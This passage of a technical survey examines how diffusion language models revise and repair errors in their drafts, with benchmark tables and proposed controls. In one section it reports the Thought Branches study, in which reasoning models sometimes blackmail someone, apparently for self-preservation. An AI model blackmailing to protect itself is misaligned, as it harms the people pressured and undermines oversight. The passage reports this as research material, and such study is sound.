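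The reasoning might also affect the answer simply by naming it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this in an autoregressive model, Qwen 2.5-3B, by giving it worked solutions with errors in the last third. Accuracy fell by 76 points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed that line. Shuffling doesn't rule out this explanation for Liao and Li's result, because it breaks up the name of the answer as well as the argument.

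In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) reduced this problem in a similar test that had LLaDA judge whether factual claims were true. Devasier locked a wrong verdict in place on the canvas, then had LLaDA write a justification around it. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted that verdict and supported the right one. In the other 56%, it supported the wrong verdict or was faulty in some other way.

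Devasier then blanked the verdict, along with words such as "true" and "unsupported" in the justification, and had LLaDA predict the verdict again. It was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when the justification came from human fact-checkers. Reasoning can therefore influence an answer without stating it, though other phrases may still have revealed the verdict. The harm was greater for true claims, of which LLaDA judged only 17.2% correctly, compared with 73.4% of false ones.

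### Resetting only part of the reasoning

A path reset throws away all 64 reasoning tokens, including any that are still useful. If only a few tokens supported the old answer, the sampler could reopen those and keep the rest. Liao and Li tested this with Dream and LLaDA on the 50-question set.

To find the important tokens, the researchers blanked the answer and recorded the probability the network gave the old letter. They then blanked one reasoning token at a time and measured how much that probability changed. They reset the answer together with the tokens that had changed it most. For comparison, they reset the same number of tokens using five random selections. The table gives the share of right answers with correct evidence.

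| Reasoning tokens reset | Most influential tokens | Random tokens (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (answer reset) | 46% | 46% |
| 16 | 49% | 45.6% |
| 32 | 66% | 49.2% |
| 48 | 70% | 59.4% |
| 64 (path reset) | 99% | 99% |

Using the scores to choose tokens makes a difference of 16.8 points when half the reasoning is reset, whereas the choice of token to reopen seemed to matter little when LLaDA failed to follow an instruction. Even so, the best partial reset reaches only 70%, and keeping the 16 least influential tokens lowers the result by 29 points compared with a path reset. Liao and Li call this an attribution–repair gap, meaning that the scores identify influential tokens but not a small set that is enough to reset.

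One likely reason is that the method scores tokens one at a time. Suppose the reasoning names the wrong city twice. Blanking either mention changes little because the other remains, so both get low scores and may not be reset. The tokens left in place can also shape the new text, since the network fills the gaps between them. On the question where Dream chose C, it chose C again after a reset of selected tokens, random tokens or the most recently written ones.

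Liao and Li also scored tokens in the opposite direction, by blanking the answer and measuring how much the probability of each reasoning token changed. Resetting the top-scoring half gave 53% accuracy, compared with 54% for a random half. This score identifies tokens that depend on the answer, but a repair has to change the tokens that the answer depends on. The rankings from the two directions were only weakly correlated (0.115).

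Partial resets also make a model more likely to follow false evidence. With the corrupt passage on the canvas, the model gave the wrong suggestion as its final answer in 64% of runs after an answer reset, and in 75% when the 32 most influential reasoning tokens were also reset.

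## Observations of revision in ordinary generation

Samplers that can revise text do so even when no one has planted errors in the draft. Researchers have counted these revisions and observed some of them directly, though usually without knowing which tokens were wrong.

### Most remasked tokens come back unchanged

Zhang and colleagues recorded every remasking while TIPS answered 1,819 maths problems. In runs with 32 passes on the full canvas, TIPS turned visible tokens back into blanks about 615 times per response, although a response has only 256 positions. It changed the token in about 40 of those cases. The two-block version remasked about 511 times per response and made about 17 changes. Across all settings, 91.5% to 98.2% of remasked tokens came back unchanged, on average after one to three passes.

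In the full-canvas runs, 36% of remaskings involved special tokens, such as the end-of-text marker, so a good part of the remasking probably happens in the padding after the answer.

*Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Frković, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with WINO, a remasking sampler that needs no training. WINO estimates how probable each visible token would be if its position were masked, and remasks the token if the estimate is below 80%. LLaDA restored about 75% to 90% of the remasked tokens, and Dream restored 80% to 95%.

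Most tokens are probably fine even in a wrong answer, so a token that returns isn't necessarily a failed repair. The return rate hardly depended on whether the answer was right. On GSM8K it was 74.6% in right answers and 77.9% in wrong ones, and on MBPP it was 81.9% in both.

Frković and colleagues also investigated why tokens return. When they replaced WINO's estimates with exact ones, which take a separate pass for each token, accuracy stayed about the same, so poor estimates aren't the cause. To test whether text written after a token favours its return, they remasked the token along with its neighbours, or with the tokens that the sampler had filled in at about the same time. The tokens came back about as often or more often, and accuracy didn't improve.

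They conclude that the limit is the network's own prediction, not the surrounding text. But their test removed only a little of the context. When Liao and Li erased a model's reasoning, keeping even a quarter of it lost much of the benefit, so text further from a token may be causing the model to generate it again.

RemeDi remasks most often in code, then in maths, and least in general text. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the stricter rules of code. On MATH-500, RemeDi averaged about 9 remaskings per 32-token block on the easiest problems and about 14 on the hardest, while its accuracy fell from 86% to 19%. It seems to give more tokens low confidence on hard problems, but the counts include any tokens that came back unchanged, so they are not evidence that it repairs more errors there.

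### Hiding doubtful tokens or reopening them at random

Remasking improves TIPS's accuracy even though it changes few tokens. When Zhang and colleagues switched it off in the trained planner, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points. A planner trained without remasking did better than the one with remasking switched off, but with 32 passes it still scored 8.4 points below the full version (47.8% against 56.2%). The gap was 6.9 points with 64 passes and only 0.8 with 16.

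Zhang and colleagues suggest that hiding a doubtful token can help the model fill other positions correctly, even if the token later returns. Suppose the draft reads "2 × 3 = 8" and TIPS hides the 8 for two passes. Meanwhile, LLaDA could work from the prompt and fill in "6 + 1 = 7". If the 8 then returned, the text would still contain the error, but the final answer would be right. A count of repaired tokens would not measure this benefit.

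They also suggest sampling noise as an explanation. Because TIPS remasks tokens at random, a token with a 90% chance of staying visible at each step would still be remasked about twice in 20 steps. In the runs they analysed, LLaDA's top prediction differed from the visible token at only 2.2% of visible positions. TIPS remasks about 18% of visible tokens per step on the full canvas, so most of the tokens it remasks probably still match LLaDA's top prediction.

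Both explanations could be partly right, and the roughly 40 changes per response could also account for the gain. An experiment could test this by letting TIPS hide tokens as usual but forcing it to restore each one unchanged. If accuracy stayed as high, hiding tokens would be enough to produce the gain.

WINO's results are some evidence against a general benefit from hiding tokens. WINO also hides doubtful tokens and restores most of them, but with 32-token blocks it raised the best accuracy by only about 0.4 points in LLaDA and 0.5 in Dream. It added more, about 3.2 points, when Frković and colleagues combined it with dUltra, a method that decides partly at random which blanks to fill. TIPS also fills blanks at random, so remasking may help it partly by undoing its own unlucky choices.

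### How text changes in DiffusionGemma

When Engels and colleagues had DiffusionGemma count the squares between 400 and 800, its answer changed from 9 to 8. Earlier, at step three, its predictions were a roughly even mixture of two texts. One had a two-digit answer, most likely 12, and the other had a one-digit answer, with every later token shifted one place to the left. The predictions settled on a one-digit answer at step four, and the 9 became an 8 once the reasoning contained the square roots of 400 and 800.

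The model may have corrected a miscount, or it may only have settled on a different reading of the question. The answer changed to match the reasoning, which looks like repair. But 400 is itself a square, so 9 is the right count if the range includes its endpoints.

Engels and colleagues report that the model often keeps an early wrong answer when replacing it would shift the rest of the text, as when a two-digit number replaces a single digit. The model also did this in cases where no text had to move. They suggest that it may be able to correct an answer only if its predictions at that position stay uncertain until the reasoning is done. This would fit how the sampler works, since the sampler can rewrite the same confident prediction at every step.

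In another case, the model replaced a token it had apparently needed. Engels and colleagues asked it to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence, where each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" instead of 3 whenever a number ended in that digit. In its successful attempts, it often wrote the 3 first, filled in the later terms, and replaced the 3 with "Gold" once those terms had stopped changing. In some other attempts, "Gold" never ranked higher than the second or third most likely token.

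The 3 was a wrong token under the rules of the task, although it was the right number for the calculation. An experimenter who scored every replaced token as a repaired error would count this one, and would also count changes of wording. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, RemeDi changes "making tests and estimators" to "developing tests and estimators", which reads better but corrects no factual mistake.

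It is also hard to tell from observation alone whether a replaced token affected anything. Engels and colleagues describe the 3 as causally necessary for the later terms. It probably was, but the network could also have computed those terms from the prompt or the self-conditioning signal, without using the 3 on the canvas. Changing the 3 to a 5 in both the canvas and the signal, while the later terms were still unsettled, would test this. If those terms came out the same, they didn't depend on the 3. Without such a test, we can't assume that a revised token was an error or that it affected the final answer.

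The squares and "Gold" cases each come from a single prompt, and Engels and colleagues list how often such behaviour occurs as an open question.

### Changes for the worse

Revision can also replace a correct token with a wrong one, as when LLaDA2.1's standard editor changed the first digit of 857 to a 6.

The evidence for whole answers is less direct. The clean controls in the TIPS corruption test all came from runs that had ended correctly. When TIPS continued them, 0.9% ended with a wrong answer in the full-canvas test, 1.7% in the first-block test and none in the second-block test. Later random choices must have caused some of these errors. But the drafts may not have contained the answer yet, so these figures don't measure how often TIPS overwrites a correct answer. Measuring that rate would require recording the answer after every step.

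Some samplers never settle on a final text. Tian and colleagues report that Tolerator makes fewer edits as refinement goes on, but the number never reaches zero. The text keeps oscillating, so the version a user gets depends partly on when the sampler stops.

### Do better benchmark scores show repair?

Most papers on remasking samplers report benchmark gains, but a sampler can score higher without correcting any errors. It might fill blanks in a better order, write longer answers or use more passes. Zhang and colleagues compared many samplers on the same maths problems, all with an unmodified LLaDA. Their comparison includes Fast-dLLM, which fills every blank where the top prediction passes a confidence threshold and never revises a token.

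| Sampler | Revises tokens | 32 passes | 64 passes | 256 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident first, full canvas | No | 37.8% | 33.3% | 29.2% |
| ReMDM, full canvas | Yes | 32.4% | 41.1% | 33.5% |
| CoRe, full canvas | Yes | 36.1% | 32.8% | 29.0% |
| Fast-dLLM, 32-token blocks | No | 37.9% | 65.6% | 67.0% |
| TIPS, full canvas | Yes | 58.5% | 63.1% | 66.3% |
| TIPS, two blocks | Yes | 58.0% | 64.5% | 68.2% |

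With 64 passes, ReMDM beats the most-confident-first sampler by almost 8 points, but this isn't good evidence of repair, because Fast-dLLM beats ReMDM by another 24 points without revising anything. Most of that lead seems to come from working in short blocks, since a version of Fast-dLLM on the full canvas never got above 33.5%. Frković and colleagues explain that LLaDA's misleading confidence in end-of-text markers makes samplers like these fill long stretches of text in a bad order. Remasking can recover some of the resulting loss, which shorter blocks avoid.

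Their own comparison supports this. They tested WINO and two other remasking samplers, Saber and COVER, against Fast-dLLM on four benchmarks. With 32-token blocks, none of the three improved accuracy consistently, and on most benchmarks all three took longer to reach their best score. With 128-token blocks, WINO raised the best accuracy by about 1.3 points in LLaDA and 1.5 in Dream, but it scored lower than Fast-dLLM did with 32-token blocks. COVER lowered Dream's GSM8K accuracy by 10.4 points with 128-token blocks.

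Frković and colleagues also let the samplers draw tokens at random and gave LLaDA 64 attempts at each problem. WINO raised the chance that a single attempt was right by about 2.6 points, but raised the chance that at least one of the 64 was right by only 0.7 points. They attribute the difference to less variety among the attempts. The difference also suggests that WINO mainly removes random slips, which some of the other attempts would have avoided anyway, and does little for problems that LLaDA almost always gets wrong.

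ReMDM's effect also varies with the task. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, it raised LLaDA's GSM8K score from 78.3% to 81.4% but lowered the scores on MATH and two programming benchmarks by 0.4 to 1.2 points. *CoRe* (Zhai, Mollah and colleagues, 2026) also found that ReMDM can make code worse.

Tolerator first fills in the whole sequence, then repeatedly blanks a random share of the tokens and fills them in again. The share starts at 80% and falls to 40%. With the number of passes held equal, Tian and colleagues found that Tolerator raised the average score over five benchmarks from 29.0% to 34.6% for Dream and from 21.3% to 24.5% for LLaDA.

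The gain on GSM8K can be much larger. LLaDA scored 22.9% after 16 filling steps and 48.4% with four refinement steps added. Extra passes alone can't explain this, because 64 filling steps without refinement gave only 41.0%. However, Tolerator also makes the end-of-text token less likely during filling, to make drafts longer. When Tian and colleagues varied only this penalty, it improved scores by 23% to 28% in relative terms. The 22.9% comes from plain decoding, apparently without the penalty, so some of the gain may be due to longer answers.

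Tolerator helps most when the sampler commits many tokens per pass, and Tian and colleagues argue that refinement removes inconsistencies between tokens committed in the same pass. If they are right, refinement does repair errors, but it masks 40% to 80% of the text at a time, which is closer to rewriting a passage than to correcting a word.

**Context-robust remasking (CoRe)** looks for tokens that become improbable when part of their context is hidden. At intervals, it selects the visible tokens where the network's top two predictions are closest in probability, masks them all at once and runs an extra pass. It then replaces the tokens that have become least probable with the network's new top predictions. In Zhai and colleagues' illustration, "a icy" becomes "an icy".

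Blanking the tokens together could help with errors that support each other. In "2 × 3 = 8 , 8 + 1", CoRe could blank both 8s in the same pass, so that neither is evidence for the other. But it would select them only if another token was nearly as probable in each place, so it will probably never test them if the network predicts both confidently.

The results below are for the base version of LLaDA. The two controls use the same amount of computation as CoRe, but one chooses tokens at random and the other by the gap between the top two predictions.

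| Benchmark | No remasking | Random tokens | Smallest gap | CoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 51.4% | 51.6% | 51.3% | 52.7% |
| MATH | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 17.1% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.2% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 17.1% |
| MBPP (programming) | 15.6% | 16.6% | 17.4% | 24.8% |

These controls make Zhai and colleagues' code results fairly good evidence that the choice of token matters, since remasking the wrong tokens gained little. The maths gains are small, and other tests of CoRe have found little or no gain. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, CoRe scored about the same as the most-confident-first sampler or slightly lower. When *Remask, Don't Replace* adapted CoRe to LLaDA2.1, the gain was 0.53 points, compared with Zhai and colleagues' 1.29 points on GSM8K. CoRe's settings may not have suited the new model.

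At 32 passes, full-canvas TIPS scores 12.1 points higher than WINO, the best of the other samplers, but at 256 passes two-block TIPS leads Fast-dLLM by only 1.2 points. *ReMaRL*, whose planner is about half the size of TIPS's, also reports leading other samplers at small budgets, from 4 to 32 passes on maths. A sampler limited to 32 passes has to commit eight tokens per pass on average, so it probably has more clashes to undo.

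Not all of TIPS's lead comes from revision, because its planner also learns which blanks to fill first. The best estimate of revision's share comes from comparison with a planner trained without remasking, and is about 8 points with 32 passes, though on a different set of problems. Some of those 8 points could come from hiding tokens rather than correcting them.

### Repairing finished answers and continuing poor drafts

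Zhang and colleagues tested repair more directly by having TIPS revise another sampler's text. Fast-dLLM first answered all 1,819 problems, and full-canvas TIPS then had four passes to revise each finished response. It corrected 5 of the 600 wrong answers and made none of the 1,219 correct answers wrong. The same planner had restored 42.5% of single random tokens planted in its own drafts, so a sampler can restore many planted tokens but correct very few wrong answers.

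The test gave TIPS little opportunity to revise, though. Its schedule called for hiding only about 11% of the canvas after the first pass and 4% after the third, and it had half as many passes as in the full-canvas corruption test. Correcting many of the wrong answers probably also required changing several tokens at once, in text that was consistent with the mistake.

In another test, a sampler based on Fast-dLLM ran on the full canvas for part of a 64-pass budget, and TIPS continued from the unfinished text with the remaining passes. When that sampler used all 64 passes, it got 23.9% of the answers right. The last column shows the results when TIPS started from a blank canvas with only the remaining passes.

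| Passes before TIPS took over | Passes left | TIPS continues the draft | TIPS starts from a blank canvas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 31.3% | 57.6% |
| 48 | 16 | 25.7% | 46.2% |

TIPS improved on the other sampler in both cases, and in 16 of the 18 combinations of budget, handover point and planner that Zhang and colleagues tried. But in both cases, discarding the draft and starting again would have worked much better. Even when TIPS took over after 16 passes and had 48 left, it reached only 40.9%, compared with 57.6% from a blank canvas with 32 passes.

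TIPS could have remasked any token in these drafts. Its schedule leaves slightly less than half of the canvas visible at the halfway point, so it could have hidden most of each draft. Evidently it kept enough to continue in the wrong direction. The other sampler does badly on a full canvas, so these drafts were probably worse than most. With two blocks, where that sampler does better, keeping the draft after the late handover lowered the score by less. TIPS scored 40.2% when it continued after 48 passes and 44.4% when it started again with 16.

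## What a repair rate shows about dependence on earlier drafts

A high repair rate shows that the model could work out the correct tokens from other information, usually the rest of the draft. The model may therefore still depend heavily on the draft, even when it removes a planted error and reaches the right answer.

### Two factors in a restoration rate

For a planted error to end as the original token, the sampler has to remove the wrong token and the original then has to come back:

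P(restored) = P(reopened or replaced) × P(original returns, given that)

The first factor depends mostly on the sampler. In plain LLaDA sampling it is zero, whatever the network predicts. The second factor depends on the network and on the tokens that remain in the draft. When the error is the model's own, the "original" is the correct token. Two of the published tests give enough detail to separate the factors.

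| Test | Wrong token changed | Right token, given a change | Restoration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCDD, five random tokens per text | 100% | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| LLaDA's own errors | 29.9% | 30.8% | 9.2% |
| LLaDA's own errors, after SCOPE | 83.0% | 60.5% | 50.2% |

The restoration rate is the share of wrong tokens that the model changes, multiplied by the share of those changes that are right. The SCDD row, from *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction*, is limited only by the second factor. In tests by Yu and colleagues, SCOPE made the model change wrong tokens 2.8 times as often, and those changes were right twice as often, so the restoration rate was 5.5 times as high.

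When a sampler overwrites tokens directly, the same prediction decides whether a token changes and what replaces it, so these two factors are harder to separate. *Remask, Don't Replace* makes a similar split between a detector, which picks out suspicious tokens, and an action, which revises them. With the same detector, remasking did better than replacement, so what replaces the tokens can vary even when the choice of which tokens to revise hardly does.

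Autoregressive models have trouble both noticing errors and correcting them. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) concludes that four such models fail to correct their reasoning mainly because they don't notice their errors. But even when the researchers showed them where the error was, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems.

### What the model rebuilds a token from

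Suppose the draft of the apples sum reads "2 × 3 = □ , 6 + 1 = 7". The network could fill the blank by copying the 6 from the next equation, by multiplying 2 by 3, or by using the prompt. All three count as the same restoration, but only the first two use the draft. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to remove the possible sources of the answer as well as the token itself.

Liao and Li come close to this with their two resets, which blank a model's answer letter and either keep or erase its reasoning. Because the letter is always blanked, the first factor is 1, and the second is the share of old letters that return. The cleanest comparison is in the condition without evidence, where the canvas contains no new reason for the model to change its answer.

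| Model | Old letter returns, reasoning kept | Old letter returns, reasoning erased |
|---|---|---|
| Dream | 84.0% | 54.0% |
| LLaDA | 86.0% | 54.0% |
| iLLaDA | 57.3% | 94.0% |

In Dream and LLaDA, keeping the reasoning adds 30 to 32 points, which means that much of the answer's apparent stability comes from the draft. The remaining 54% is about twice the 25% expected from guessing among four letters. The prompt probably accounts for most of that.

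iLLaDA does the opposite, and its 94% can't come from the old reasoning, which is gone. Its old letters were right 33% of the time and matched the user's wrong suggestion 23% of the time, which is not far from random guessing. One explanation is that iLLaDA has a favourite letter that it falls back on when it has no evidence, and that its own reasoning sometimes moves it away from that letter. Nobody has tested this. If it is right, a token can return almost every time because of a habit, with no help from the draft and no sign that the token is correct.

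An extreme case comes from autoregressive models. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether one sentence of reasoning depends on an earlier one by deleting the earlier sentence and having the model write the later one again. They could not run the test on neighbouring sentences because the model always took its most likely token, so when they deleted the latest sentence, it wrote the same sentence again. The restoration rate is 100%, but it doesn't show whether the next sentence needs the deleted one. Blanking a diffusion model's token right after the sampler commits it creates almost the same situation.

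*Thought Branches* has the best evidence that part of a text can be both easy to rebuild and important. Its experiments used a scenario in which reasoning models sometimes blackmail someone, apparently to protect themselves. The researchers removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning and had the model continue 100 times. The model often expressed the same idea again later, so they kept resampling until the idea did not return, and counted the attempts.

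When a sentence was removed only once, every kind of sentence seemed to matter about equally. When the idea was kept out completely, sentences about planning the blackmail had a clearly larger effect on the outcome than the rest, and they were also hard to remove. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts and had almost no effect. In this case, repair had hidden how much the model depended on its plans.

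### When repair would mean that drafts do not matter

Repair would show that the model doesn't need its drafts if the model got both the original token and the final answer from the prompt alone. Researchers can test this by erasing everything the model has written. If the token and the answer then come back as often as they do with the rest of the draft in place, the draft added nothing.

Dream meets part of this condition on free-form questions, where it was right 65% of the time with its old reasoning and 64% after a full restart. LLaDA does not, because it was right 8% of the time with its old reasoning and 57% after a full restart.

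XDLM's repair rate on Wikipedia passages fell from 70.8% to 33.3% as the share of random tokens rose from 10% to 50%. This is evidence that, in ordinary text, the network depends on the rest of the draft to repair a token. If it didn't, damage to the rest of the draft wouldn't matter so much.

What a repair shows also depends on which token was replaced. The model would restore the full stop at the end of the apples sum in nearly any draft. It would probably restore the 7 from the prompt alone, if it can do the sum in one pass. In a long calculation that the model can't finish in one pass, it needs to keep intermediate results on the canvas or somewhere else between steps, so restoring one of them is weak evidence that it could have managed without it.

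### Restored or not, answer changed or not

A restoration rate is more informative when the experimenter also records what happened to the answer in the same run. The table compares each run with a control run that had no planted error.

| | Answer matches the control | Answer differs from the control |
|---|---|---|
| **Original token restored** | The token was redundant. The run doesn't show what later text would have done with a lasting error. | The error probably spread before the repair, so other tokens depended on it. |
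| **Original token not restored** | Later steps worked around the error, the answer was already on the canvas, or the replacement was just as good. | Later steps probably used the error. |

If the sampler draws at random, a single changed answer could be due to chance, so the experimenter has to compare how often each outcome occurs with and without the planted error.

Zhang and colleagues report only totals for TIPS, but when each response has one planted error, the totals limit how many runs can fall in each cell. In the first-block test, TIPS restored 838 of 1,095 tokens, and 54 of the answers were wrong. Even if all 54 wrong answers came from the 257 runs where TIPS didn't restore the token, the other 203 of those runs (79%) still ended with the right answer. On the full canvas, the same calculation gives at least 585 of 602 (97%). So most runs with an unrestored error belong in the bottom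 left cell, where the answer is right anyway.

The totals set much looser limits on the top right cell. Between 0 and 54 of the restored runs in the first block could have ended with a wrong answer.

**Repair after the error has spread.** Some exposure to the error is unavoidable because the network has to read the draft before the sampler can act on its predictions. In the first-block test, TIPS fills at least nine blanks on average after that first pass, all with predictions made while the error was visible. Restoring the original token later doesn't fix any of the new tokens that already reflect the error. The timing of the repair and the number of blanks filled before it therefore matter as well as the repair rate.

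Something similar happens inside a single pass of an autoregressive model. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, corrupted part of a model's input and then replaced its internal values at some positions with values from a clean run. In the first layer of a ten-layer model, replacing the values at a corrupted position affected the output about 20 times as much as replacing them at an uncorrupted one. A few layers later, replacing values at corrupted positions had almost no effect, and most of the effect came from uncorrupted positions, because these had already taken in information from the corrupted ones.

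The same pattern appeared in five pretrained language models, though at different depths. None of them was a diffusion model, which can also pass the damage on from one denoising step to the next.

Garg and Beck's models often gave the right answer while the wrong tokens stayed in the input. In these cases the token restoration rate is zero, even though the model recovered. The small models learned to do this from clean number sequences alone. Garg and Beck then trained the ten-layer model further on sequences with half of the numbers corrupted. After this training, its accuracy fell to 50% at 90% corruption, up from 40% corruption before. The model did no worse on clean sequences.

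In the five pretrained models, a simple classifier distinguished corrupted from clean input almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00. Predicting from the first layer whether the model would fail to recover was harder, with an average AUROC of 0.78. A network can therefore contain clear evidence of the corruption and still be unable to undo it.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" in the reasoning of autoregressive models. On GSM8K problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though their reasoning still contained the error and reached a wrong conclusion. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B openly corrected it in 42.7% of cases and gave the right answer after uncorrected reasoning in 20.1%.

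One explanation for the silent recoveries is that the models ignored their reasoning and solved the problem again from the question. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question, and the recoveries continued. The reasoning usually repeats the question's numbers, so the models could probably still redo the sum. If so, they ignored the planted mistake but relied on the text around it.

Silent recovery was much rarer for mistakes the models made themselves. Based on the published shares, 0% to 11% of the responses with naturally wrong reasoning ended with the right answer. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because natural mistakes are more common on problems the model can't solve at all. But the difference is another reason not to apply a result for planted errors to natural ones.

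### How much of TIPS's repair could be chance?

TIPS remasks many correct tokens, so it would restore some planted errors even if it couldn't detect any. Over a whole run on the full canvas, it remasks an average of 18% of the visible tokens at each decision. Seven decisions remain after an error is planted. If every token had an 18% chance of being remasked each time, 1 − 0.82⁷, or about 75%, would be remasked at least once. That is well above the 42% to 46% of errors that TIPS restored, so chance could explain the result.

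In the two-block version, the average is 34% and three decisions remain in the block, which gives 1 − 0.66³, or about 71%. With one error in the first block, TIPS restored 76.5%. This is only slightly higher, so detection seems to explain little of the repair rate.

However, these are averages over whole runs, and TIPS can't reopen as many tokens near the end. In the block version, its schedule leaves only 22%, 15% and 7% of the block blank after the last three decisions. A better baseline is a blind sampler that follows the same schedule but gives every position the same chance of being visible. The schedule also limits the share of visible tokens TIPS can reopen, just as it limits σ in ReMDM. Before the first of these decisions, 71% of the block is visible, and afterwards 22% is blank, so TIPS can reopen at most 22/71, or 31%, of the visible tokens on average. The limits for the next two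 decisions are 19% and 9%.

| | Full canvas | First block |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions left | 7 | 3 |
| Reopened by chance, at the whole-run average | 75% | 71% |
| Reopened by a blind sampler on the same schedule | 67% | 39% |
| Most that random reopening could reach | 77% | 49% |
| Restored by TIPS, one planted error | 42.5% | 76.5% |

A token must be reopened before it can be restored, so TIPS must have reopened at least 76.5% of the single errors in the first block. Random choice on the same schedule could have reopened at most about half. Even with eight planted errors, TIPS restored 66.6%, which is still above that limit. This is fairly good evidence that the planner detects random tokens in the first block, and the whole-run average would have hidden it.

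The full-canvas result doesn't settle whether TIPS detects errors. A blind sampler that reopened 67% of the errors and restored the original in about 63% of those cases would match TIPS. But over the whole run, TIPS reopens tokens only about half as often as such a sampler would (18% against roughly 35%). If that is also true near the end, its own chance rate would be closer to 40%, and TIPS would have to detect some errors to reach 42.5%.

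All these figures combine ordinary words and padding. If TIPS rarely reopens padding, it can reopen ordinary words at a higher rate than the ceiling. This should matter least in the first block, which is mostly text, and more in the second, where many answers have already ended. Zhang and colleagues could settle the question from their existing runs by counting how often untouched words reopened at the same steps.

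### The older test with written reasoning

Researchers planted mistakes in the reasoning of autoregressive models before anyone did so in diffusion drafts. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, wanted to know whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning or whether the model writes the reasoning to fit an answer it would have given anyway. They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

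1. The model writes its reasoning for a question.
2. A second model rewrites one sentence so that it contains a mistake.
3. The experimenters delete everything after that sentence, and the first model continues from there.
4. The model gives its final answer, and they check whether it is still the same.

In one example, 24% of television owners have at least four televisions. The second model changed this figure to 20%, and the first model then calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. Since 6% wasn't among the options, it chose 4.67%, which was also wrong.

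The last column of the table is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the mistake went in.

| Question set | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 31% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 21% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 7% |

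Lanham and colleagues took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model wasn't relying on its reasoning, but it could also mean that the model noticed the planted mistake and corrected it later. The first explanation is more likely for ARC Easy, because the model scores 96% without any reasoning. A model can also depend on its draft without benefiting much from it. On LogiQA, the reasoning hardly improves accuracy, but a mistake in it still changes nearly a third of the answers.

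Another test cut the reasoning short without adding a mistake. This changed fewer answers than adding a mistake did on all eight question sets, which suggests that false information does more harm than missing information. But the model rewrote the rest of its reasoning only in the test with mistakes, and because it sampled its words at random, some answers might have changed even without a mistake. A control in which the model rewrote the same part from the correct sentence would have shown how many.

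In later tests, models corrected more errors, sometimes saying so and sometimes not. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), every model recovered from some of the planted errors, including models that weren't advertised as able to correct themselves. All except DeepSeek-R1 still lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

An autoregressive model can't revise the planted sentence, so these tests cover only the bottom row of the two-by-two table. They also delete everything after the mistake, whereas a diffusion canvas keeps text on both sides of it, including words written when the original token was there. To run the older test on a canvas, an experimenter would have to plant the error and blank everything the sampler committed after the original token, which would remove many of the clues that make repair easy.

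### Controls for a sound test

Experimenters can't skip these controls by reading the draft and judging which tokens the rest relies on. When Levy and colleagues asked 80 people to pick which of four earlier sentences a later sentence depended on, they were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. A test that measures both repair and dependence needs the following:

- A clean run from the same draft, with the same random draws and the same number of passes.
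- Matched random reopening, in which a second version of the sampler reopens as many tokens at each step but picks them blindly. The difference in restoration rates between the two versions is the part that detection explains.
- Plausible errors as well as random ones, ideally wrong tokens that the model itself gives a fair probability. In *Thought Branches*, handwritten sentences and sentences from other contexts barely changed how often models chose blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model produced in that context had much larger effects, and some of them stopped the blackmail entirely. Random tokens are even further from what a model would write, so they may understate its dependence on its drafts.
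- Early and late errors, with the number of remaining passes varied separately, because an early error has both more text to affect and more passes in which to disappear. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), a wrong first step typically cost autoregressive reasoning models 3.7 to 11.4 points of accuracy, though the largest Qwen3 model was unaffected.
- Changes to several tokens that agree with one another, such as "2 × 3 = 8 , 8 + 1 = 9". If the model restores the 6 here, it can't have copied it from the rest of the sum. A draft from another run that made the same mistake would be a natural source for such changes.
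- Edits to both channels where there are two, as with DiffusionGemma's canvas and self-conditioning signal, first separately and then together.
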